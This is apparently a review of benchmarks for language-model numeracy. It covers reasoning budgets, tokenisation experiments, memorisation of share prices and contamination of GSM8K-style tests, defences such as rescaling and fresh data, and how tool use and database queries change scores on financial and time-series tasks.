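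Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) show more clearly which tasks need a large reasoning budget. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, they tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on nine tasks with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Almost all the models were perfect at finding the largest or smallest number, sorting a list and placing a number in the right interval. They also did very well at addition and averages, with or without much reasoning. On multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, the models that reasoned little or not at all scored below 60% on a measure that is roughly the share of leading digits a model gets right before its first error. Models with a large budget did much better, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

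A limit of 8,000 tokens could therefore make a model fail some multiplications it would otherwise get right. Companies' settings also aren't equivalent. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), which tests how well AI agents look up financial figures, Claude models could use up to 8,000 tokens for reasoning, while OpenAI's and Google's models ran at a setting called "high". Reasoning can't be switched off completely in Google's models, so their baseline included some. Reasoning added 9.0 points for OpenAI's model and 2.8 for Claude Opus, and *FinRetrieval* warns that part of the difference may come from the settings. Reporting accuracy at several token limits, and how many replies reached each one, would be more informative than one score per model.

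### Why models handle numbers badly

Li and colleagues suggest five reasons for the low scores on NumericBench:

1. The tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, breaks numbers up.
2. Models learn from text in which arithmetic symbols are ambiguous. For example, 246\*369 could be a password.
3. Models write a number from left to right, but written arithmetic goes from right to left. To write the 7 in 16 + 56 = 72, a model already has to know about the carry.
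4. Models mark each token with its position, so the 12 in 12 + 26 has a different representation from the 12 in 26 + 12.
5. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, recognises patterns instead of following explicit algorithms, and there are limits on what it can compute.

They tested none of the five reasons, so their experiments show when models fail but not why. Reasons 2 to 4 are also mainly about written sums, while some of the worst scores came from summary questions about stock and weather data.

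DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two share a tokeniser, position marking and architecture. V3 got 35.8% of the weather comparisons right, and R1, which reasons at length, got 98.8%. Training and a reasoning budget were enough to overcome whatever held V3 back on these questions. This result limits how much the shared features can explain.

#### Tokenisation

Yang and colleagues tested how the tokeniser affects arithmetic by training models of 0.9 billion parameters from scratch to add and multiply numbers of up to eight digits. They changed only whether a token held one, two or three digits. One-digit tokens gave the best results, and their lead was large on numbers longer than those in training. Much smaller and somewhat larger models gave similar results. The tokeniser therefore affects how well small models do arithmetic.

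Tokenization may matter more for the numbers a model writes than for those it reads. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained very small models to add three-digit numbers, using all four combinations of single-digit and whole-number tokens in the question and the answer. A model that writes 578 as one token has to pick it from 1,000 possibilities in one step, and its training treats 579 as just as wrong as 123. A model that writes one digit at a time picks each of the three digits from ten possibilities and learns from each choice separately.

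According to Baeumel and colleagues, models that wrote their answers in the same form learned in much the same way, whatever the form of the question. The final scores support this less clearly. In the best saved copies of each version, models that used digits throughout scored 100%, models that used whole numbers throughout scored 85.3%, and the two mixed versions scored 98.9% and 98.6%, so using digits in either the question or the answer was nearly enough for a perfect score. The models' internal activity is stronger evidence. Just before the answer began, a simple statistical readout could recover all three digits from models that wrote whole numbers, but only the first digit from models that wrote one digit at a time.

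If tokenisation matters mainly when models write numbers, it can't explain much of NumericBench's multiple-choice results, because the models replied with only a letter. It could still explain errors in arithmetic, where they had to write a number. Kreitner and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since frontier models sort and compare numbers almost perfectly even though their tokenisers split them.

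NumericBench scores don't show an advantage for one-digit tokens either. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits. On number lists, Llama 3.1 70B did better than Qwen2.5-72B at retrieval (37.3% against 28.8%), worse at summary questions (24.7% against 31.9%) and about the same at comparison. The two models differ in many other ways, but a strong effect of the tokeniser on reading would probably have shown up more consistently. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did unusually badly when the numbers in a sum had separators or other formatting, and concluded that one-digit tokens may have contributed to the drop but don't fully account for it.

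Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 conference papers on numerical and mathematical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10% reported how the models they tested split numbers into tokens, and 69% compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

#### Training, writing order and position

NumericBench partly tests whether ambiguous symbols confuse models, because some of its arithmetic questions use "a+b" and others "a plus b". Ni's "arithmetic in context" is probably the version in words. Models should do better with words if symbols confuse them, but the differences in the four columns range from −0.2 to +2.2 points. Multiplication signs may be more confusing than plus signs, but if so, the effect on the total is small.

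A broader version of the idea, that models see too few varied numbers in training, has better support. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, some brief extra training on their number tasks. It then equalled or beat GPT-4o on several of them, including adding decimals and finding the larger number, but improved little at understanding digits. When they also changed the trained model's tokeniser or position marking, it got worse, so anyone who wants the benefit of one-digit tokens has to choose them before the model's original training starts.

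Training small models on reversed numbers, with the ones digit first, helped them add longer numbers. Padding the numbers with zeros to equal length helped by about the same amount. Padding doesn't change the order of calculation, so the benefit seems to come mostly from lining up matching digits. This is evidence that writing order isn't the main obstacle, at least for addition.

To study position marking, Yang and colleagues trained small models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of up to twenty. Models with rotary embeddings, the method used in Llama and many other models, did worse on the longer numbers than models with another method or no position marking. The rotary models had learned a shortcut that depended on the lengths seen in training. This shows that position marking affects how well models handle longer numbers, but it doesn't test the argument about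 12 + 26 and 26 + 12. None of these experiments tests the limits of the transformer, which remain a theoretical concern.

### Answering without the data

A benchmark can also fail to measure numerical reasoning because models can answer its questions without looking at the numbers. The obvious control is to remove the data and ask the questions anyway. Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, state the requirement as

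p(A | x, Q) ≫ p(A | Q)

where A is the right answer, x the series and Q the question. The right answer should be much more probable when the model has the series than when it has only the question.

Their own first set of questions failed this test. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, invent scenarios such as a coffee shop's sales over a day, write code to generate a matching series, and write four-option questions about it. They asked models the questions with and without the series. Random guessing would score 25%.

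| Questions | GPT-4 without the series | GPT-4 with the series | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About one series | 92.6% | 92.3% | Not tested |
| About two series | 51.3% | 52.7% | 67.0% |
| About two series, with a wrong option edited to resemble the right one | 28.4% | 28.4% | 61.7% |

Without the control, 92.3% would have looked like mastery. A much weaker model, LLaMA-7B, also got 78% without the series. Merrill and colleagues then had GPT-4 write questions about pairs of series, and discarded almost half of them because GPT-3.5 could answer them without seeing either series. GPT-4 got about half of the remaining questions right, with or without the data. It may have recognised the style of its own correct answers, because its score fell almost to chance when the researchers edited the options by hand in 144 questions. These models are long out of date, but a benchmark whose questions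 come from a language model can still have the same flaw.

*QuAnTS* (Divo, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) asks about people's movements, recorded as the changing coordinates of 24 joints. As a control, Divo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the questions alone. On multiple-choice questions with three options, it scored 33.3%, the same as guessing. On yes-or-no questions it scored 64.5%, which is well above chance, because the test has roughly 5,000 such questions and a guesser would rarely score more than a point or two from 50%. Divo and colleagues nevertheless describe this score as close to guessing. The model had trained on many thousands of similar questions, so it may have learned which wordings usually go with "yes".

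When a correct description of the movements replaced the coordinates, the model got over 99% of both the yes-or-no and the multiple-choice questions right. It could therefore follow the questions and reason about the answers, so any difficulty lay in working out the movements from the numbers. With the coordinates written out as text, it scored 62.9% on yes-or-no questions and 34.0% on multiple choice, no better than without them. But on questions that asked for an answer in words, the coordinates raised its score from 0.21 to 0.88 out of 1, as marked by another language model. It could evidently get some information from the numbers, so its failure on multiple choice may be partly due to the format.

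Yin and colleagues used the same control, testing models without the series, to improve their questions while building MMTS-Bench. When a language model wrote questions about real series from a single prompt, models got about 57% right without the series, compared with 37.5% expected from guessing. Writing the questions in three stages, starting with a detailed description of the series and ending with checks, lowered this to 44%. After experts reviewed the questions, it was 35%.

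Li and colleagues compare models with random guessing, but not with a model that sees only the question and the options. Such a model would probably do no better than chance on most NumericBench questions, since it can't tell on which date a share first reached 61.76 yuan without the price data. It might do better on some, such as the question about long runs of rising numbers, whose answer is nearly always 0 for short lists. The comparison would take little compute, because it leaves out the data, which makes up nearly all of the benchmark's input.

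## Memorised data and reused questions

A model can also answer correctly because its training data included the question with its answer, or only the data behind the question, such as the daily prices of a famous share. The tasks affected by this contamination depend on which of these the training data included. A separate risk is that developers may train a model on many questions of the benchmark's type without using any from the test itself.

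| What the model met in training | Where it helps most | Where it helps little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test question and its answer | Any task in a fixed, public set | Newly generated questions |
| The data behind the question | Predicting the next value or the trend | Counting or averaging values given in the prompt |
| Many questions of the same type | Tasks built from a few templates | Unfamiliar kinds of question |

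Suppose a model is given 150 days of share prices and must count the days on which the share closed above its opening price. Having memorised the prices hardly helps, because they are already in the prompt and the model still has to make 150 comparisons. But if the model must predict whether the price will rise the next day, and it has memorised the next day's price, it already has the answer.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, suggest asking in such cases whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened afterwards. It would change for a forecast or a judgment about which risks in a report matter, but not for copying a reported figure.

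### What GPT-4o remembered

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for economic and market figures by name and date, with no data in the prompt. The version they used was trained on data up to October 2023, so later dates served as a control. They asked for the closing value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, on 8,488 trading days before the cutoff. They also showed the model each day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date.

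| Request | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500, direction of the daily change | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Exact date of a day's headlines | 47.0% right | 7.9% right |

The 0.61% covers periods with very different errors. In a variant of the test, the average error was 1.39% for the 1990s but 0.03%, or about one point on an index of 4,000, for 2016 to 2023.

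When the prompt included the closes of the two previous days, the error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% before it. The index usually moves by around one percent a day or less, so a model can get this close without memorisation by copying the previous day's close. Memorisation shows more clearly in the direction of the change, which GPT-4o got right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff and 54.4% after. A benchmark that scores forecasts only by percentage error could therefore miss a lot of memorisation.

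Recall was weaker for small companies. In the decade before the cutoff, the average error for month-end share prices was 3.2% among the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% among the smallest.

GPT-4o's error on share prices was 0.37% for Meta but 36% for Apple. Share splits are a likelier cause of this gap than the dilution of older data in the training material, which Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest. Meta had never split its shares, while Apple had done so several times. Nearly all of the Apple error is underestimation, as would happen if the model recalled split-adjusted prices and the answer key held unadjusted ones. After the cutoff, GPT-4o overestimated Nvidia's price by 436% on average, as it would if it expected several hundred dollars for a share that had since split ten for one. If splits are the cause, GPT-4o remembered Apple's prices much better than a 36% error would normally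 mean.

These tests didn't cover weather. A model has probably read the S&P 500's level far more often than the humidity at a given latitude and longitude, so it seems unlikely to recall exact weather values. General knowledge of a climate could still help it make a forecast or rule out some dates for the hottest day of the year. Asking a model for a few hundred weather values by place and date, without giving it the data, would be an easy way to find out whether it has memorised them.

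NumericBench's printed examples use records from the second half of 2024 and nearby months, so GPT-4o can't have memorised those values when Li and colleagues tested it. Models trained since then may have had both the prices and the public file of questions and answers in their training data.

### Hiding names and dates

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asked about US economic growth in later quarters. When the rule appeared only in the system message (the developer's standing instructions), GPT-4o was right 98% of the time about whether growth exceeded 2.5%. When the user's message repeated the rule, it declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and got 9 of the other 13 right. Even the lower score is hard to interpret, because a model could give the same answers whether it had set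 its knowledge aside or was only acting as if it had.

Hiding identities worked better for single headlines than for company earnings calls. The researchers replaced the names, places, numbers and dates in the opening statements of the calls with placeholders. GPT-4o still named the company in all 74 of Apple's calls and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of them. For the smallest third of companies, it named the company 31% of the time. With single masked headlines about the largest companies, it named the right one 7.5% of the time. That is five times the rate of random guessing, but it would have scored 7.0% by always naming the company with the most headlines.

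A price series consists of numbers, with no telltale phrases. *MemTrial* (2026) asked several models for the returns of broad asset classes on a given date. Their answers correlated with the real returns for dates before each model's cutoff, but hardly at all for later dates. It also tested a simple portfolio-choosing agent with the dates hidden. Using GPT-4.1 mini, the agent beat an equal split between the assets by 0.13 percentage points a month before the cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points afterwards. With the dates visible, it beat the equal split by 0.08 points before the cutoff and trailed it by 0.08 points afterwards, so hiding the dates didn't narrow the gap.

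If a trading agent does worse on data from after its model's training cutoff, the model may have recognised the earlier period from the numbers, or the earlier years may have happened to suit its strategy. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that market conditions also change at the cutoff, so a drop in performance alone can't prove memorisation.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test that avoids this comparison. It asks the model separately whether the outcome was a rise or a fall, and reads off from its output probabilities how likely it is to recall the answer. In outline, a regression then estimates

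outcome = α + β × forecast + γ × recall + δ × (forecast × recall)

If δ is positive, forecasts predict better where recall is stronger, which suggests that the model is relying on memory. The test needs the probabilities of the model's first output token, which some companies don't provide.

*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a finding that models remember the release dates of economic data only approximately and are sometimes off by several days. Such approximate recall is enough to answer a question about a month's trend, but not one about an exact day.

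### New problems in an old style

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models had memorised GSM8K by using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because large numbers make problems harder for models. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was no harder.

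Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or none. For a model that scores 70%, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so gaps of 6 or 8 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but gaps of 2 or 3 could be.

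Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger gaps between their scores on GSM8K and on the new problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Memorisation inflated scores but did not replace the ability to solve problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems and still solved more than half of them.

### Old problems with new numbers

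For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, 5,000 in all. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and GPT-4o hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores, while changing only the names had little effect.

Models' scores fell by up to 65% on GSM-NoOp, the set with supposedly irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally.

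The statistics don't support such a broad conclusion. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the spread of scores across the 50 versions of the test as a sign of fragility. Llama 3 8B's scores, for example, ranged from about 69% to 81%. But *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, shows that the scores of a model with a fixed 74% chance of solving each problem would vary at least as much on tests of 100 questions, with a standard deviation of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100), or 4.4 points.

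The new numbers were also larger. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the replacement is drawn from between 100 and 500. The same post estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers like the original ones and 82.1% of the time with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but the other templates may not behave the same way.

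Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked all the templates. They measured the size of the numbers in a problem by adding up their base-10 logarithms, so that each extra digit adds about one. For 20 open-weight models, they then fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × variant + b₂ × size + u

where "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and u is the difficulty of the template. Without the size term, the drop was statistically significant for only 8 models. Adding it removed the significance for four of those. When models wrote a short program instead of doing the sums themselves, the effect of large numbers disappeared.

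A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since the comparison uses only 100 original problems. Eight of the twenty results were significant, far more than the one expected by chance at a 5% threshold. So some small models did get worse, but often for reasons such as arithmetic or the prompt format. Only two models seemed to rely mainly on learned patterns.

Current models score near the maximum on the set, as GPT-5.4 did in Ni's re-test. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports similar scores for Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude's much lower score in Ni's test was probably due to a marking fault. Apple hasn't released GSM-NoOp, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* generated its own 945 distracting details. With all 945 included, models lost about as much accuracy as in 2024. A second model then classified only 117 of the details as truly irrelevant. On those, models lost at most 2 points,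 which could be chance with so few questions. A careful reader might reasonably use the other details, such as baskets that referees later reclassified as two-pointers.

### Practice on the question type

Training on similar questions can raise a score more than memorising answers does. *TSAQA* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 210,000 questions about time series, with 70% set aside for training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.9% before this training and 85.3% after it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, scored 65.1% without the training.

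Llama probably did learn something about time series, but it may also have learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark. In one question type, the model sees a piece of a series and must pick which of four other pieces comes next. The wrong pieces come from different series, so a model can learn to rule them out without working out how the original series continues. Llama's score on this type rose from 41.0% to 97.4%. Jing and colleagues also split the questions at random, so pieces of the same long series could end up in both the training and the test questions.

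Models such as PATRA, which Lu and colleagues trained on questions about time series, may be useful for answering such questions. But their scores aren't comparable with those of general models that weren't trained on the question format. A fairer test would use a question type and a data source that appeared in neither model's training.

### Rescaling a price series

One defence against remembered prices is to change the numbers while keeping the shape of the series. Take the ten closing prices used earlier:

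9.4, 9.7, 9.9, 10.2, 10.6, 10.1, 9.8, 10.3, 10.9, 10.4

Multiplying them by 3.7 gives 34.78, 35.89, 36.63 and so on. Adding 50 instead gives 59.4, 59.7, 59.9 and so on. The table compares the answers, with changed ones in bold.

| Question | Original | Times 3.7 | Plus 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day of the highest close | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Runs of three or more rises | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change from first day to last | +10.6% | +10.6% | **+1.7%** |
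| Largest one-day rise (yuan) | 0.6 | **2.22** | 0.6 |
| Average close (yuan) | 10.13 | **37.48** | **60.13** |
| Days above 10 yuan | 6 | **10** | **10** |
| First day above 10 yuan | 4 | **1** | **1** |

Neither change affects answers that depend only on the order of the prices. Percentages stay the same only under multiplication, and differences in yuan only under addition. The last two questions become trivial unless the threshold changes too. With a threshold of 37 yuan for the multiplied series or 60 yuan for the shifted one, the answers are 6 and 4 again.

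A program that rescales a full stock record has to multiply the opening, high, low and closing prices and the total trading value by the same factor, and leave the volume unchanged. If it multiplies the closing price but not the opening price, the share appears to close above its opening price every day. Scaling down can also turn a small rise into a tie, because 9.78 and 9.79 times 0.37 both round to 3.62.

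Rescaling a price series stops a model from relying on memorised prices, but not on its memory of whether they rose or fell. If the prompt still names the company and the dates, a model that remembers a fall on the next day can predict it at any scale. Removing the dates prevents this but rules out questions about weekdays or months. Shifting the dates is a compromise, but weather records must be shifted by whole years, or the hottest days could appear in January. Jing and colleagues go further than rescaling and normalise each series, as PATRA does, but this also preserves the direction of every change.

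### Fresh, synthetic and private tests

Testing on data from after a model's training cutoff is the cleanest defence against memorisation in forecasting. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of economic indicators before the official release, when no model can have memorised the figures. However, such data accumulate slowly. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had only 17 months after GPT-4o's cutoff, and a score based on 17 up-or-down forecasts has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The data also become unusable for newer models with later cutoffs, and outsiders usually cannot verify the cutoff date a company reports.

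Synthetic series have no real history that a model could have memorised. The generators that Gwiazda and colleagues attached to their answer options can produce as many series as needed, but a developer can use the same public code to produce practice questions. Synthetic data also can't show whether a model forecasts real markets or weather well.

Private test sets reduce the chance that questions enter training data, but don't rule it out. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k, but to test commercial models they had to send the problems to the companies' servers. They assumed that companies don't normally train on such requests, and kept back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. They also promised to publish the set by June 2025. Outsiders can't check a private set's answer key until it is published, which is a serious drawback because audits have found many errors in the answer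 keys of public sets.

Generating new questions from old templates is easy and stops models from relying on memorised answers, but models can still benefit from practising on similar questions. Zhang and colleagues object that such variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, since a model that has learned to solve one version can solve them all.

New versions of NumericBench's number lists would be easy to make. A program could draw 1,000 fresh lists, apply the same templates and compare a model's scores on the fresh and public lists. At scores around 98%, a two-point drop on the fresh lists would be about three standard errors, enough to suggest that the model had seen the public questions.

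## Whether scores carry over to real work

NumericBench makes a model read every number itself, but people with a question about share prices can usually give the model a file or a database and let it write a program. A benchmark score is useful to them only if it helps predict how well a model answers questions this way or handles data that no program can read directly.

### One count, two procedures

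Take a question of the kind NumericBench asks: on how many days between 31 July and 13 December 2024 did a share close above its opening price? A model that reads the records itself has to do the following:

1. Find the record for 31 July.
2. Read the opening and closing prices and compare them.
3. Add one to the count if the closing price is higher.
4. Move to the next record and repeat until 13 December.

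A model that reads each price with 99.9% accuracy still gets the count wrong about one time in six when there are about 180 prices. The wrong count is usually off by only one or two, so the error is easy to miss.

A model with access to a database looks at the column names and a few rows, writes a query, runs it and copies out the result. The query could be:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM prices
WHERE date BETWEEN '2024-07-31' AND '2024-12-13'
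  AND close_price > open_price;
```

The database makes every comparison correctly, whether the period has 90 days or 90,000, but the model can still misunderstand what the table contains.

| What the model overlooked | Effect on the count |
| --- | --- |
| The table holds several companies | The query counts the rising days of all of them |
| The table stores prices as text | The database compares them character by character, so it ranks 10.2 below 9.9 and misses a rise from 9.9 to 10.2 |
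| The date column includes the time of day | The period ends at midnight as 13 December begins, which leaves out that day's prices |
| The closing prices allow for a later two-for-one split, but the opening prices don't | Closing prices before the split are half their real size, so hardly any of those days count |

Mistakes in a query don't become more likely as the series gets longer, but they can throw the count off by far more than one or two. They are also easier to catch, because a colleague can check a three-line query in a minute, whereas checking a count done by reading means redoing it.

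### Programs for financial questions

Khatuya and colleagues' system for FinQA works similarly and got 75.3% of the test questions right. A small language model picks out the facts that a question needs from a page of a company report. GPT-4 then uses those facts and a few worked examples to write a short Python program, which separate software runs.

Although software did all the arithmetic, accuracy fell from 80.6% on one-step calculations to 52.4% on those with more than two steps. It was also lower when a question needed both the table and the text (63.3%) than when the table alone was enough (81.0%). Most of the system's errors came from faulty logic, which running a program doesn't fix.

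In longer documents, finding the right numbers is a bigger problem. For *FinMMDocR*, Tang and colleagues wrote 600 new questions about financial documents and adapted another 600 from an older benchmark, DocMath-Eval. The documents average 51 pages. The models answered by writing programs, and the best, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 58.0%. In a sample of 100 of its failures, 78 involved misunderstanding the document, for example by taking a wrong value from a chart.

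Tang and colleagues also argue that extraction matters more than calculation, citing the drop in accuracy as questions require more values. This evidence is weaker because questions that need more values also tend to need more calculations. o4-mini got 63.9% on questions with up to four values to extract and 51.5% on questions with more, but splitting the questions by the number of calculation steps gives almost the same figures (63.4% and 52.1%).

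### TQTS-Bench

Many companies keep measurements such as server loads and sensor readings in time-series databases, which are designed for large amounts of data in time order. *TQTS-BENCH* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can query them. A model receives a question, a description of how the database is organised, and the name of the database system, and has to write a query that returns the right data. The benchmark has 6,125 questions about 97 databases, which run on 23 systems with different query languages. In one question, the model has to find a sensor's average temperature in each of the last 24 hours.

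A language model drafted the questions and queries. Two people then independently wrote a query for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the expected result. Lyu and colleagues rate a question's difficulty by how many kinds of operation it combines.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts (10% sample) | 95.7 | 85.5 | 81.9 | 87.3 |
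| Claude Opus 5 | 62.8 | 42.9 | 41.9 | 49.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62.7 | 40.6 | 35.4 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 63.3 | 37.7 | 32.9 | 44.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3 | 37.2 | 34.1 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.9 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 22.5 |

The gap between people and models may partly reflect working conditions. The experts used a tool that let them run a query, look at the result and revise it, while the models apparently wrote each query once. In real work, programmers and current coding agents can usually revise their queries too.

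Lyu and colleagues examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures in a sample of 600 questions. About 75% of the failures involved errors in the query language, 61% involved misunderstanding the question, and 17% involved choosing the wrong part of the database. Many failures fell into more than one group. In one misunderstanding, the question asked for the largest changes and the model looked only for the largest increases. A model that queries a database avoids reading the data, but it may still have to read a very long description of the database. These descriptions averaged 381,000 tokens in the cases where the model chose the wrong part of the database, against 115,000 in its other failures.

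To test how much the unfamiliar languages mattered, Lyu and colleagues took failures that involved only language errors, moved the data to an ordinary database and asked for SQL, the standard query language. The model then got 32.2% right. They conclude that the languages caused the failures, not the difficulty of the questions, but about two thirds of the queries still failed in a language that models know well. Some of the improvement could also come from having a second attempt, since the model had already got all of these questions wrong.

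A model analyzing share prices in a spreadsheet can write ordinary Python or SQL, so these scores probably understate how well it would do. They are a better guide for engineers who query monitoring systems.

### The same questions with and without tools

The cleanest evidence on tools comes from testing a model on the same questions with and without them. Khatuya and colleagues list older FinQA results for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. It scored 25.6% when it answered directly, 40.4% when it first reasoned in words and 64.5% when it wrote a program.

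*Backtrader-Bench* (2026) tests models on 30 multiple-choice questions about algorithmic trading. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 73.0% over ten runs without tools and scored 90.0% in a single run in which it could write and run code. It got all ten easy questions right either way. On the other twenty, its accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%, a gain of five questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 30 questions took 83 to 103 minutes with tools and 1 to 8 minutes without them.

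*TimeART* reports a larger comparison on MTBench, whose questions pair a time series with a text. Its models could call 21 ready-made tools, including a trend classifier and a forecasting program. The table shows average accuracy over the twelve sets of reasoning questions for the four models that have complete results with and without the tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools and worked examples |
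| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatTS 7B | 38.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.5 | 59.5 |

The models in the second column had worked examples as well as tools, so their scores don't show the effect of tools alone. Qwen3 8B, a small Alibaba model, scored 43.8% with tools but no examples, so the tools added about 2 points and the examples another 8. On Time-MQA, it did better with five tools (43.5%) than with all 21 (40.3%). Tools can also lower scores when the answer is in the text. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89.1% to 78.2% with tools on one set of questions about financial news.

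None of these comparisons uses NumericBench's stock and weather questions. Such a comparison would be simple to run, since a model could load the records from a file with one line of code.

### Should a benchmark forbid tools?

The best reason to test models without tools is that they also misread things when they use tools. The failures in *FinMMDocR* happened before any calculation, and a program that receives the wrong number returns the wrong answer. Models can also misread what a tool returns. Two people checked individual tool calls for *TimeART* and found that Qwen3 8B set the tool's parameters correctly 55% of the time and interpreted its output correctly 58% of the time. A test of reading alone can expose such a weakness, which is harder to identify in a long chain of steps.

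The argument that scores don't carry over to real work is strongest for NumericBench's stock and weather data, which were already structured before Li and colleagues wrote them out as text. Anyone with the original data has no good reason to have a model count through the text, so a low score can reflect a method nobody should use.

The difference matters less for short lookups. Someone who pastes a small table into a chat window may well want an immediate answer, and running code took minutes longer in *Backtrader-Bench*. But direct reading isn't always cheaper. When Pham and colleagues tested models on long documents, the most accurate set of tools also cost less than giving the model the full text.

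A ban on tools therefore seems reasonable for reading a few values but much less so for adding up hundreds. When a benchmark allows tools, the score depends on which ones. *FinRetrieval* tests whether models can find 500 specific financial figures. Claude Opus found 90.8% of them when it could query a structured financial database and only 19.8% with web search alone. Daloopa, which produced the benchmark, sells financial data and so has an interest in that result, but a gap of 71 points is hard to dismiss. Models also did 5.6 points better on US companies, which *FinRetrieval* traces to differences in how countries name financial years. Because of these differences, a model can query the wrong year without getting an error.

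### Models and people on annual reports

The August 2026 study by Spörer comes closer to office work. It uses six questions about each of 495 annual reports, covering the main financial figures, the cash flows, total revenue, revenue growth, the business segments and the company's legal form. Only revenue growth normally needs a calculation, so the test mostly measures finding and reading information in long documents.

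Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 86.7% and Kimi K2.6 83.5%, all above the human reference of 82.8%. But the comparison favours the models. A search program gave each model the five passages that best matched the question, and Spörer leaves out of the models' scores the 575 of 2,967 questions for which these passages didn't contain enough information. The human figure has no such exclusion, because people had to find the information themselves.

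Across all twenty models, accuracy was 77.9% when the passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they weren't. Including the excluded questions lowers Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 88.4% to about 74%, nine points below the human reference. The lower score isn't a fair measure of the model either, because it couldn't search the report again as a person would. The study supports the claim that the best models read a suitable passage very well, but not the claim that they beat people at the whole task.

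Spörer warns that 82.8% is a best case for people. The annotators worked on the task full-time for several weeks, had no deadline and were told to check every answer against the report. Analysts under time pressure might do worse, though they might know the companies better. Nobody tested them. The figure comes from an earlier version of the benchmark. Spörer has since reworded all six questions to make them less ambiguous and corrected some reference answers, so people might score higher on the current version.

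Some of the remaining errors are debatable. Only two of the twenty models gave the expected answer about Unilever's business segments in 2021. The answer key lists five areas in which the company planned to grow, but most models gave the three divisions in its formal accounts, which many accountants would call the segments.

### Charts of prices and weather

Gwiazda and colleagues had a language model write questions about real series, and models score lower on these. The models saw the data as a chart and chose among four options, so guessing would score 25%.

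| Model | Share prices (209 questions) | Weather (95 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.7 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.2 | 36.8 |
| o3-mini | 55.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.4 | 23.2 |

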